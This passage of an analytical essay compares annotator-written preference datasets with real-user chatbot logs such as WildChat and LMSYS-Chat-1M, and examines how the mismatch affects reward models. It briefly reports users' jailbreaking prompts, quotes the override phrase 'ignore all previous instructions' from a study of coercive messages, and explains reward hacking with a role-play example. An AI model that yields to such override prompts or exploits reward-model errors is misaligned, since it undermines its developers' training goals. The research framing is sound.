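|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Annotators | 18.9 | 2.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Llama 2 comparisons | Annotators | 31.4 | 3.9 | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 3 comparisons | Annotators | 44.5 | 3.8 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33.4 ± 69.9 | 2.34 | Zhao and colleagues |
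| Dolly | Employees | 110.3 ± 261.1 | 1.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free site | 69.8 ± 143.5 | 2.02 | Zhao and colleagues |
| WildChat | Visitors to a free site | 295.6 ± 1,609.2 | 2.54 | Zhao and colleagues |

Zheng and colleagues measured two of the same collections and reported figures similar to the other team's, 36.9 tokens for OpenAssistant and 69.5 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both teams counted tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model.

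WildChat's mean prompt length is nearly 16 times that of Anthropic HH, but its standard deviation is more than five times its mean. Since no prompt can be shorter than zero tokens, a spread that wide requires some extremely long prompts. If 98 of every 100 prompts had 70 tokens, about the average for LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the other two contained pasted documents and had 11,400 tokens each, the mean would be about 297 tokens and the standard deviation about 1,590. Those figures are close to WildChat's, yet the median would still be 70.

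The real distribution is certainly messier than the one in the example, and Zhao and colleagues' table gives no medians, but the example shows that most WildChat messages could be about as long as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The difference in means is better evidence that some users paste in very long texts than that the typical user writes 16 times as much as an annotator.

People also copied long jailbreaking prompts from websites into WildChat to try to get the model to break its safety rules. These prompts have little effect on the mean message length. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent prompts. Even if each use had 1,000 tokens, they would add fewer than four tokens to the mean across 2.6 million messages.

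Dolly's prompts are longer than those of LMSYS-Chat-1M, although Databricks employees wrote them for a dataset. The likely reason is that Databricks gave the employees a list of task types, some of which came with a reference passage to summarise or answer questions about. If the count includes these passages, a minority of the prompts would be very long, which is consistent with a standard deviation more than twice the mean. InstructGPT's annotators also wrote long prompts when told to include worked examples. The short prompts in the table come mostly from annotators who had an empty chat window and no material to paste into it.

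Annotators' dialogues do not consistently have more or fewer turns than real users' conversations. Meta's annotators averaged more turns than users of either free site, and OpenAssistant's average falls between those of the two sites.

The average of 2.3 turns for Anthropic HH probably understates how long those conversations were, because each comparison contains the conversation only up to the point where the replies were compared. A four-turn conversation can therefore appear as records of one, two, three and four turns, which average 2.5. An average of 2.3 would fit original conversations of three to four turns, which is consistent with the roughly four comparisons that Bai and colleagues usually obtained from each. Zheng and colleagues probably counted the chosen and rejected versions separately, since they list 338,704 conversations, about twice the 166,353 comparisons that Touvron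 and colleagues count in the same data. Touvron and colleagues report an average of 3.0 turns.

Datasets with similar average conversation lengths can also have different distributions. About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Those with more than one turn must average nearly five. A project that asks every annotator for four turns could have a similar overall mean but few very short or very long conversations.

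Zhao and colleagues also read samples of WildChat and observed that users frequently changed topic. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then requested code for a web page that would split a shared bill. They don't report a rate, so the observation doesn't show whether users change topic more than annotators do.

Zheng and colleagues' table lists 143 users for Anthropic HH and 210,479 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) repeats the figure for Anthropic HH. However, 143 may not be the number of people who wrote the dialogues, because it equals the number who answered Anthropic's demographic surveys, and most of the red-teamers in Ganguli and colleagues' project did not answer. Anthropic's annotators were still a very small group by comparison, but the exact ratio is unknown.

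### How much of the content is sexual or abusive

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for sexual, violent, hateful and similar content, on user messages from several collections:

| Collection | User messages that the tool flagged |
|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.00% |
| OpenAssistant | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 6.05% |

The rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a random sample of 1,000 conversations, or roughly 2,000 user messages. With sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 3.8%, and the range is wider if flagged messages cluster in the same conversations. Zheng and colleagues ran the tool on the whole log and found a flagged message in 5.4% of conversations. Their figure is higher partly because they counted a whole conversation as flagged if any message in it was, whether from the user or the model.

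Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of flagged user messages in WildChat and 62% of flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A second program, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both programs. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one program had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so the rate from either program alone is probably too low.

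A few people can account for many of these messages. The most common jailbreaking prompt in WildChat, which asks the model to write explicit stories, occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users, an average of about 18 uses each.

OpenAssistant's low rate could reflect what its volunteers wrote or what its moderators deleted. Kilcher and colleagues scored both deleted and retained messages with Detoxify. Sexual explicitness averaged 1.39% across the 3,422 deleted messages and 0.18% across the 71,359 retained ones. Restoring the deleted messages would raise the average only to about 0.23%, so deletion seems to explain little of the gap. However, the sample left out unfinished conversations and may have missed some that moderators stopped at the opening prompt.

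The volunteers probably wrote little sexual content or hate speech in the first place, because they knew that the dataset would be public and that others would check each message for both. Dolly's writers wrote for their employer. WildChat's users had also agreed to publication, but they were anonymous and nobody rated their messages.

Zhao and colleagues did not test Anthropic HH, which includes red-teaming conversations. An annotator who tries to make a model insult someone and a WildChat user who wants an erotic story may both set off a moderation tool, but a single percentage of flagged messages doesn't distinguish their aims.

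### What they ask for, and in which languages

Zhao and colleagues used a program to sort 1,000 WildChat conversations, and it put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis or explanation of decisions, and only 6.7% under coding. Zheng and colleagues instead grouped similar prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that most concerned coding and software. They left out prompts shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters, which would exclude brief greetings and long pasted documents. At least two of their 20 groups contained many near-copies of the same template, possibly submitted by scripts.

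The ranking of tasks in WildChat depends on whether one counts conversations or people. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to label 5,000 English conversations by task, with at most one conversation from each IP address. Requests for explanations were most common, followed by information retrieval, code generation, editing and story writing. In a second sample of 1,000 conversations without that limit, story writing was most common, which Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute to a few heavy users. The habits of prolific people can therefore affect a log of real use as well as a collection written by a few dozen annotators.

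Nobody appears to have run either classification on annotators' prompts. The closest published figures are for Llama 3, where general English accounts for 82% of the comparisons, coding for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%. The coding share is almost the same as WildChat's, but it reflects how Meta assigned the work as well as what annotators chose to ask, and it counts comparisons rather than conversations.

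LMSYS-Chat-1M contains so much coding that task mix could account for the whole difference in average prompt length between it and the Llama 3 annotators' dialogues. The annotators' coding prompts averaged 113.8 tokens and their general English prompts 36.4. With a mix of 43% coding and 57% general English prompts, their average would have been about 70 tokens, the same as for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Task mix can't explain WildChat's much higher mean, since coding makes up only a small share of that log.

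Languages vary as much among the real-user logs as between logs and annotators:

| Collection | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 56% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| WildChat | 53% | 13% | 12% | 3% |

These shares, from Zhao and colleagues, probably reflect where each project found its contributors. Kilcher and colleagues credit OpenAssistant's many Spanish messages to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish machine learning community. Anthropic HH and Dolly contain only English.

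Counts of languages are less reliable than shares. Zheng and colleagues report 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 user prompts and found 65 in the same log and 68 in WildChat.

### Personal details

People with real problems may reveal more about themselves than annotators who make problems up. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a commercial detector from Microsoft to search WildChat for personally identifiable information, such as names, addresses and account numbers. Zhao and colleagues had already tried to remove this information, but the search still found some in more than 70% of the sample, including a real passport number.

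The 70% doesn't mean that most users revealed who they were. Most of the detector's matches were names of people and organisations, and it cannot distinguish the name of a user's boss from that of a character in a story. It also wrongly labelled some program code as web addresses. The same detector would flag the names in a wedding speech that an annotator invented for a couple called Priya and Tom.

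The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 look for sensitive subjects, such as sexual preferences and drug use, that fall outside the usual categories of identifying information. Almost 15% of conversations mentioned at least one. Messages can be private without containing a name. One user wrote that they felt lonely because their parents were divorcing, and another asked what a particular fee on an HSBC bank statement meant. People also pasted in work emails and private messages, often to have them translated or rewritten, and the detector found identifying details in 48% of translation requests.

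No study seems to have run the same searches on annotators' dialogues, so the difference in disclosure has not been measured. OpenAssistant's rules would have reduced disclosure, since contributors could label a message as containing personally identifiable information and moderators would then review it. A fair comparison would also have to separate true details from invented ones, because an annotator who invents her parents' divorce would get the same score as a user who describes a real one in the same words.

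### Predicting one collection from another

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether one collection "covers" another. They trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on the opening prompts from each collection, then measured how well it predicted opening prompts from the others. The measure was the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ_t log P(token t | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The NLL is about 2.08 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, and about 2.77 if it gives each a probability of 1/16, so a lower number means a better prediction. The researchers used 70% of each collection for training and 30% for testing.

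The model trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share) better than any model except the one trained on the same collection being predicted. It also came close to the best score on Dolly and on Alpaca, whose prompts a language model wrote. In a second test, the researchers converted 10,000 opening prompts from each collection into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with the others and also spread into areas where the others had none.

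This is reasonable evidence that WildChat contains most of the kinds of opening request that annotators write. It says very little about how common they are. Suppose that only a share α of WildChat's prompts resemble OpenAssistant's. A perfect model of WildChat would then do worse at predicting an OpenAssistant prompt than a perfect model of OpenAssistant by at most

extra loss per prompt = log(1/α)

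When α is 1%, the extra loss is at most about 4.6 per prompt. An average OpenAssistant prompt has 33 tokens, so the extra loss is at most about 0.14 per token, much less than the 0.69 difference in the example above. One collection can therefore cover a second collection well even if 99% of the first collection's prompts are of a completely different kind.

For an assistant trained on annotators' dialogues, it would be more useful to know how well a model trained on OpenAssistant or Dolly predicts WildChat. Zhao and colleagues plot these results too, but discuss only the predictions of the WildChat model. The raw scores in that direction would need care, because a prompt containing random-looking code is hard for any model to predict. It would be better to subtract the score of a model trained on WildChat itself:

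gap = NLL(trained on annotators, tested on WildChat) − NLL(trained and tested on WildChat)

Dolly has about 15,000 examples and WildChat hundreds of thousands, so unless the training sets were of equal size, the WildChat model may predict other collections better simply because it was trained on more text. The test also uses only opening prompts, which leaves out the corrections and changes of subject that come later in a conversation.

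### Date, model, interface, language and filtering

Average prompt length can rise substantially even when all the prompts come from users. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 52.3 tokens per prompt in an early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, while Chiang and colleagues report 94.9 across all the votes the site had collected by January 2024. This rise of about 43 tokens is larger than the gap between Llama 2's annotators and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It may partly reflect how the researchers selected the first 33,000 conversations, but people may also have learned to ask for more, or newer models may have handled longer requests. Such changes over time could also affect comparisons with Anthropic's annotators, who wrote their prompts before ChatGPT existed.

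The model also affects length directly because each one accepts a limited amount of text, so users can't paste a long report into a model that can take only a few pages. WildChat's users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while many LMSYS-Chat-1M users talked to Vicuna and other small open models.

The interface can affect the number of turns. Conversations in Chatbot Arena average 1.2 or 1.3 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes conversations from the site's ordinary chat window. Visitors to the Arena could vote after the first answer and needed to continue only if they couldn't decide. In Anthropic's interface, choosing an answer led to another message.

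Language can distort the token count, because Llama 2's tokenizer tends to use more tokens for Chinese or Russian than for the same content in English. About 47% of WildChat's turns are not in English. If people wrote equally long messages in every language, and each non-English turn needed three times as many tokens as its English equivalent, WildChat's average would still be about 152 tokens in English terms, eight times Anthropic HH's average.

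Before publication, Zheng and colleagues tried to delete whole conversations that contained personal information, while Zhao and colleagues removed only the personal details. Users with real problems may include more personal information in their longest messages, so deleting whole conversations could make a log more closely resemble annotator-written dialogues.

### Callers on the same system

Comparisons using the Pittsburgh bus line avoid many of these problems, because recruited callers and the public spoke to the same version of the same system. Besides talking more, the recruits in the study by Ai and colleagues gave more yes-or-no answers and took fewer actions relative to the system, which the researchers saw as a sign of passivity. Some remaining differences came from the callers' surroundings. When the system first asked what it could do, it picked up only background noise from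 20% of the public, compared with 2% of the recruits, who called from a quiet laboratory.

Black, Burger and colleagues (2011), in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, repeated the comparison with several systems on the same line. Speech researchers from around the world first called each system with assigned trips, shown mostly as pictures. The team then connected three of the systems to real callers in July and August 2010, for 14 days each. The first figure in each cell is for the researchers and the second for the public:

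| | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per turn | 2.87 / 2.15 | 2.73 / 2.22 | 2.25 / 1.63 |
| Turns per call | 18.3 / 16.2 | 10.3 / 9.6 | 14.7 / 11.0 |
| Calls with a correct result | 64.9% / 60.3% | 89.4% / 64.6% | 74.6% / 71.9% |

System 3 was the best of the three for researchers, but System 4 was the best for the public, so a developer who relied on the researchers' test calls would have chosen the wrong system. System 3's fall of nearly 25 points is far larger than chance would explain, while the small falls for the other two could be due to chance. Black and colleagues attribute much of the change to speech recognition. System 3 misrecognised 27.9% of the researchers' words and 42.5% of the public's. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made callers' answers easier to recognise.

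The researchers were not paid annotators, and most knew little about Pittsburgh, so needing a bus was not the only difference between them and the public. But both studies found that people with an assigned task used more words per turn than people with a real one, the reverse of the gap between Anthropic HH and WildChat, so not needing the answer doesn't always make people brief. The bus callers only had to give a place and a time, whereas a WildChat user who needed a real report summarised could paste in the whole document.

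## Are the public logs a fair sample of real users?

The people in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M chose to use a free research site instead of an ordinary product, and some of the conversations came from scripts, so the logs are not a random sample of the people who talk to AI assistants. Each contains about a million conversations, which would be enough if the sample were random. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a service with 700 million weekly users from a sample of about 1.1 million messages.

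### Who uses a free research chatbot?

WildChat's site offered GPT-4 for free while OpenAI charged ChatGPT users for it. It also attracted people who could not easily use ChatGPT. About 30% of its users' IP addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer the service.

Zhao and colleagues believe that most of their users had some connection to the IT community, because Hugging Face mainly serves people who build AI software. People also shared the site's link on several Reddit forums, whose members may be over-represented. The researchers warned that such users could ask too many coding questions, but coding turned out to be a small part of the log. Where people heard about the site is therefore a poor guide to what they will ask.

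WildChat's users had to consent to publication, which probably kept some requests out of the dataset. A nurse who wants help rewriting a note about a patient may close the window when she reads that the researchers may publish her conversation. Anonymity probably brought in other requests, since someone who wants an explicit story may prefer a site that doesn't ask for a name. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted more toxic content than the site would have received if it had required registration.

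Asking for consent did not deter everyone with confidential material. In *WildVis*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used a search tool to find a user in the logs who appeared to work for an immigration firm and had pasted in clients' sensitive details. LMSYS-Chat-1M's site obtained consent through its terms of use, which may have deterred fewer people than WildChat's two separate warnings.

### Testing models on LMSYS-Chat-1M

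According to Zheng and colleagues, most users of the LMSYS site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. The site suited this purpose, with a list of models to choose from and sliders that controlled how random the answers were (*RAW*, 2026). *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) calls the site "gamified" and gives this as one reason for using WildChat instead.

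A visitor to Chatbot Arena might enter a riddle they already know the solution to, then vote for the model that gets it right. The visitor is unpaid but, like many annotators, doesn't need the answer. Comparing annotators with users in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes Arena conversations, may therefore understate how much annotators differ from people who do need one.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) treats the log's conversations as "evaluation sessions". The researchers searched 777,453 English conversations for hostile or coercive messages, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. Coercive wording appeared in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second and 0.74% of twelfth. Insults and threats instead rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth. The researchers conclude that some users arrived with a prepared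 attack, while others became frustrated during the conversation.

The coercion figures are rough. When Zeng and colleagues had a language model check a sample of the matches, it judged 82% of the jailbreaking matches genuine, but only 16.5% of the matches for demanding language. Many of the false matches were ordinary classification tasks that told the model to answer yes or no. Even if every match were genuine, coercive messages would be a small part of the log. The researchers warn against treating the figures as rates for deployed assistants.

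Repetition affects much more of the log. More than a third of the opening prompts that Zeng and colleagues examined were duplicates. Some duplicates come from different people, since thousands may begin with "hello", but one person who sends the same test question to five models also creates five conversations. The 6,403 messages that matched jailbreaking patterns contained only 2,199 distinct texts.

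Zheng and colleagues kept duplicates so that the dataset would reflect what the site received. Because some of the repeated prompts look scripted, they warn that their topic breakdown "might not reflect the real-world topic distributions". The large share of coding in that breakdown is therefore weak evidence of how often people in general ask for code.

The prompts also depended on which models the site offered. Even after Zeng and colleagues removed duplicates, the share of opening messages flagged for harassment was about 15 times as high for some models as for others. The models' answers can't have provoked these messages, because the messages came first. Either different people chose different models, or the same people adapted their prompts to the model, and the release doesn't contain enough information to separate the two.

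### Templates and scripts in WildChat

The *WildVis* tool maps conversations by the meaning of their opening prompts. Deng and colleagues noticed a cluster of WildChat conversations in which users asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had outlying clusters about chemistry. WildChat also seemed to contain more creative writing than LMSYS-Chat-1M. The map shows only 1,500 conversations from each log, and the researchers intend the tool for exploration rather than final measurements.

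Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) have since counted such repeated prompts in WildChat-4.8M, an extended release that runs to July 2025. The version they analysed contained about 3.2 million conversations, probably because the public version leaves out those flagged as toxic. They called a conversation "templated" if it was one of at least 100 that began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 such templates, which accounted for 39% of the dataset.

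| Template | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Playing a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go | 200,698 |
| Writing prompts for Midjourney | 145,547 |
| Labelling names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 |
| Translating recipe data from English into French | 15,589 |

Many of these prompts resemble requests from other software. For example, a developer could have written a script that used the free chatbot to translate a recipe website, one recipe at a time. The need for the translation would be real, but nobody would read each answer and decide what to say next. The Midjourney template may be different, because a person can paste it in by hand and then type "a fox in the snow".

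All of the ten most common templates except the Midjourney one came in bursts after September 2024. Removing templated conversations did not eliminate the bursts, so Hicke and Tomlinson used only conversations from before that month in their main analysis. Removing the templates that remained made little difference to the trends in that analysis.

The bursts can't explain the long prompts in the original WildChat release, which ends before them. The Midjourney template could have contributed. If all 145,547 conversations with the template were in the original release, and each template had 1,000 tokens, removing those conversations would lower the mean prompt length from 296 tokens to about 254, still 13 times the mean for Anthropic's annotators.

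Studies of the extended release are more vulnerable to distortion by templated prompts. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 conversations from Australian addresses between April 2023 and July 2025, and its description of the dataset does not mention removing such prompts. The paper found that translation was the most common specific task, but a few scripts could account for many of the translations.

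### One address, several people

Both teams estimated the number of users from IP addresses. This method can undercount users when a whole university shares one address. It can also overcount them, since one student may use three addresses in a day, at home, on a phone and in the library. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded any address associated with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses, an average of about 218 each. Fewer than 0.2% of the addresses had supplied about 21% of the conversations. Some may have belonged to universities or companies, but the rule would also exclude a single very active person.

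The original release averaged about five conversations per address, and the extended one averaged fewer than two. Many new people may have tried the chatbot once. The number of addresses also jumped at the same time as the number of templated prompts, so a script sending requests through many addresses could also explain part of the change.

These errors matter most for studies that follow individuals, such as Zhu and colleagues' work on how WildChat users settle into habits. Hicke and Tomlinson also studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where account logins and cookies identify people more reliably, and found that users changed their behaviour very little. This supports the general finding about habits, though they measured tasks and message complexity rather than wording. However, Bing users settled on a narrower range of tasks over time, while all but the most active WildChat users widened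 theirs.

The public release of LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no timestamps or user identifiers, so outside researchers can't use it for such studies or calculate how much of the log came from its most active users.

### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson had the same language model sort Bing Copilot and WildChat conversations into the same categories, so their figures can be compared directly. The Bing data come from 11,905 users of its English-language interface between April and September 2024. The researchers averaged each person's conversations before averaging across people, so that the heaviest users would not dominate:

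| Subject | Bing, active 1–10 days | Bing, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days | WildChat, active 26 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
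| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

WildChat users most resembled the most active Bing users, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that "power users" are over-represented in WildChat. One might try to correct for this by giving occasional users more weight. If a_g is the weight given to activity group g and s_g is that group's share of creative writing, the corrected share is

share = Σ_g a_g · s_g

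The weights add up to 1, so the reweighted share must lie between the lowest and highest group shares, which are 14.9% and 21.6% for WildChat and 3.5% and 6.4% for Bing. Reweighting by activity can't make the two services match, because even occasional WildChat users wrote far more fiction and poetry than regular Bing users.

Bing Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belongs to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the study and 49% at the end. WildChat also includes other languages and conversations from an earlier period. The two groups of users differed greatly, but the comparison doesn't show which group was more like the users of another assistant.

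### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In OpenAI's study of a much larger service, Chatterji and colleagues classified messages that adults with consumer accounts sent to ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up about 77% of use, and computer programming only 4.2%.

Ma and colleagues applied OpenAI's categories to the Australian part of WildChat. They classified most conversations as "doing", meaning that the user wanted the model to produce something, compared with 40% of messages in OpenAI's sample. They also classified most conversations as work-related, but that result isn't comparable with OpenAI's because the two studies defined work differently. Ma and colleagues included academic tasks, such as a student's essay, and general productivity tasks, while OpenAI included only messages likely to be part of a job.

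Providers' own figures differ as well. Chatterji and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 usage report, in which programming accounted for 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. In ChatGPT, technical help, a category that covers programming, calculation and data analysis, made up just over 10% of work-related messages in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the kinds of people who use each assistant. A developer therefore can't assume that another company's log, even a complete one, represents the prompts its own users send.

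Who uses ChatGPT and what they use it for also change quickly. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, compared with 48% by June 2025. Even a perfectly representative sample from 2023 would therefore be a poor guide to who used ChatGPT in 2025.

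Providers publish totals rather than conversations, so outsiders can't use these reports to measure topic drift or check whether people corrected bad answers. OpenAI's researchers did not read the messages. They tested their classifiers against human judgements of WildChat conversations. They also released their labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so WildChat could be compared with ChatGPT using the same categories.

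### Files, memory, agents and companies

WildChat's chatbot couldn't search the web, open files or remember earlier conversations. It was also text-only, so users couldn't ask it to create or analyse images and other media. Such requests grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages during OpenAI's study. The lack of file uploads may also have lengthened WildChat's prompts. Someone who wanted a contract summarised had to paste it into the message, while a user of another assistant could attach it and type a short request. The WildChat prompt would look longer even though both models had to read the contract.

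A WildChat user would have to describe the format they want each time, while a signed-in user with a history can ask for "the usual format". Long agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps with little supervision, is also missing from the logs. A programmer might ask an agent to repair a failing test and send one more message an hour later. In between, the model would work almost entirely with code and program output.

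The public logs show only part of how companies use assistants. Some people used WildChat for work, including an apparent employee of the immigration firm, but neither log covers tools that companies provide to their staff. OpenAI's study also excludes its business, enterprise and education plans, as well as people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help became a smaller share of ChatGPT use partly because programmers moved to coding agents and other tools outside the chat window.

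The extended WildChat release is the most recent of the large open logs discussed here, but scripts affect its latest months most. ShareGPT and BIDD, two other collections that Zhu and colleagues mention, are much smaller. The *ThoughtTrace* conversations include models from 2026, but their participants were paid. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat as unrepresentative but probably the best public dataset available.

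### Which differences from annotators remain?

Even allowing for all of these problems, WildChat has far more authors than Anthropic's early dialogues. If only one in ten WildChat addresses represented a separate person, the original release would still have about 20,000 users, whereas at most a few hundred people wrote Anthropic's early dialogues.

Real users also supply their own material, which annotators often lack, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on WildChat. About two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked the model to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text the user had provided. Since writing made up 24–36% of messages, these requests were roughly 16–24% of all use. But the logs can't show how much longer real prompts are than annotators' prompts, because the logs' average lengths differ so much, and Hicke and Tomlinson give Bing's message lengths only relative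 to a baseline.

WildChat's rate of sexual content is much less likely to hold on other services. The site was anonymous, and a few hundred people repeatedly used the same jailbreaking prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of WildChat messages, while conversations about pornography made up 0.6% of occasional users' activity in Bing Copilot. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and Microsoft's restrictions may have reduced the Copilot figure, but it gives no reason to expect WildChat's rate on a mainstream service.

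Annotators' dialogues may contain enough coding to reflect how people use consumer assistants, even if they contain less than the public logs. Coding made up 7% of Meta's Llama 3 comparisons, which is closer to ChatGPT's 4.2% than to the large share in LMSYS-Chat-1M. That could still be far too little for an assistant used mainly by programmers.

Turn counts did not differ consistently between annotators and real users, and they also change over time. The average number of user messages in a Bing conversation grew by about half in six months, so two samples taken months apart from the same service could differ more than annotators and users do.

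## What does the mismatch do to the deployed assistant?

A reward model is likely to make more mistakes on kinds of request that were rare in its training data. If e(c) is how often it prefers the worse of two answers to requests of kind c, and q(c) is again their share of use, then

error in use = Σ_c q(c) · e(c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only three kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Share of collected data, p | Share of use, q | Reward model's error, e |
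|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Writing | 25% | 60% | 28% |
| Role-play | 5% | 20% | 40% |

The reward model is wrong 23% of the time on the collected data (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.40) and 28.8% of the time in use (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.40).

A test on annotators' data would therefore understate the error by 5.8 points. The damage the mismatch does is a separate quantity, which depends on how good the reward model would have been with different training data. Suppose the developer had collected the three kinds of request in the proportions of use, and the error rates had been 23%, 24% and 30%. The error in use would have been 25%, so the mismatch would have added 3.8 points to the error. To measure this increase, a developer has to train a model twice, on different conversations, and test both versions on the same users.

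### How training exploits the errors

Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's occasional mistake into a habit of the assistant's, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely even when the reward model has overrated them. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) treats avoiding this problem, known as reward hacking, as central to learning from human feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues limited it in InstructGPT with a penalty for moving away from the model they started from. Leaving aside a term that preserved the model's earlier abilities, training maximised the average of

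r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the assistant now gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully maximized this average, overrating an answer by δ would multiply its odds by exp(δ/β), compared with scoring it correctly.

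Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a gruff sea captain. In 2% of its replies, the starting model drops the character and lists facts about ships. The lists deserve the same score as the other replies, but the reward model was trained mostly on factual questions and scores them 0.2 points too high. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a study of reward models, sets β to 0.05 in its main training runs. At that value, training to the limit would multiply the odds of a list by about 55, raising lists from 2% to 53% of replies. Developers usually stop training before then. They can also raise β, but then the assistant learns less from the scores that are right.

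The prompts used for reinforcement learning may differ from those used to train the reward model. For InstructGPT, customers supplied all the reinforcement learning prompts, while annotators wrote a fifth of those used to train the reward model. The assistant may therefore be trained on requests that the reward model scores inaccurately.

*RewardBench 2* describes an experiment on this kind of gap, in which researchers trained the same starting assistant with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The assistant began at 54.1, and a comparable model trained directly on preference comparisons reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the assistant to about that level, so large differences in reward models' average accuracy may have little effect on the assistant.

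But the assistant did significantly worse when its reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in reinforcement learning. It did even worse when the reward model came from a different model family. The prompts came from two existing mixtures of preference data, so the experiment shows that a mismatch in prompts can do harm but doesn't measure how much harm annotators' prompts do.

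### When a mismatch does no harm

If the reward model is equally accurate on every kind of request, its average error doesn't depend on p or q, so the developer doesn't need them to be equal. Accuracy can be equal across requests when a skill transfers from one kind to another. For example, a reward model that has learned from recipe questions to prefer answers that respect the user's conditions may apply the same preference to wedding speeches.

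Some abilities come mainly from the underlying model. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than some built on Llama models ten times the size. The choice of preference data made no clear difference to judging mathematics, but it did affect how well the reward models judged factual accuracy, safety and whether an answer stayed on topic. Having too few mathematics prompts from annotators might therefore do less harm than having too few that test these other qualities.

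Ouyang and colleagues found signs that InstructGPT's training transferred to tasks it rarely covered. More than 96% of the training data was in English and very little of it was code, but the model could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more requests for stories.

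The evidence is limited to examples from prompts that the researchers picked to illustrate the behaviour, and they did not measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages, and its published answer about a short program was not quite right.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT also offered several theories, which suggests that its training transferred poorly to questions with false assumptions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few of the training prompts contained such assumptions. Anthropic's researchers hoped to fill a similar gap by suggesting that annotators ask about adding machine screws to pasta.

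The people who use an assistant may also judge its answers differently from annotators. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of people they weren't trained on by dividing their contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the groups in training. The drop is small, but the contractors left out were doing the same paid job, so the test doesn't show how well the models predict the choices of someone who needs the answer.

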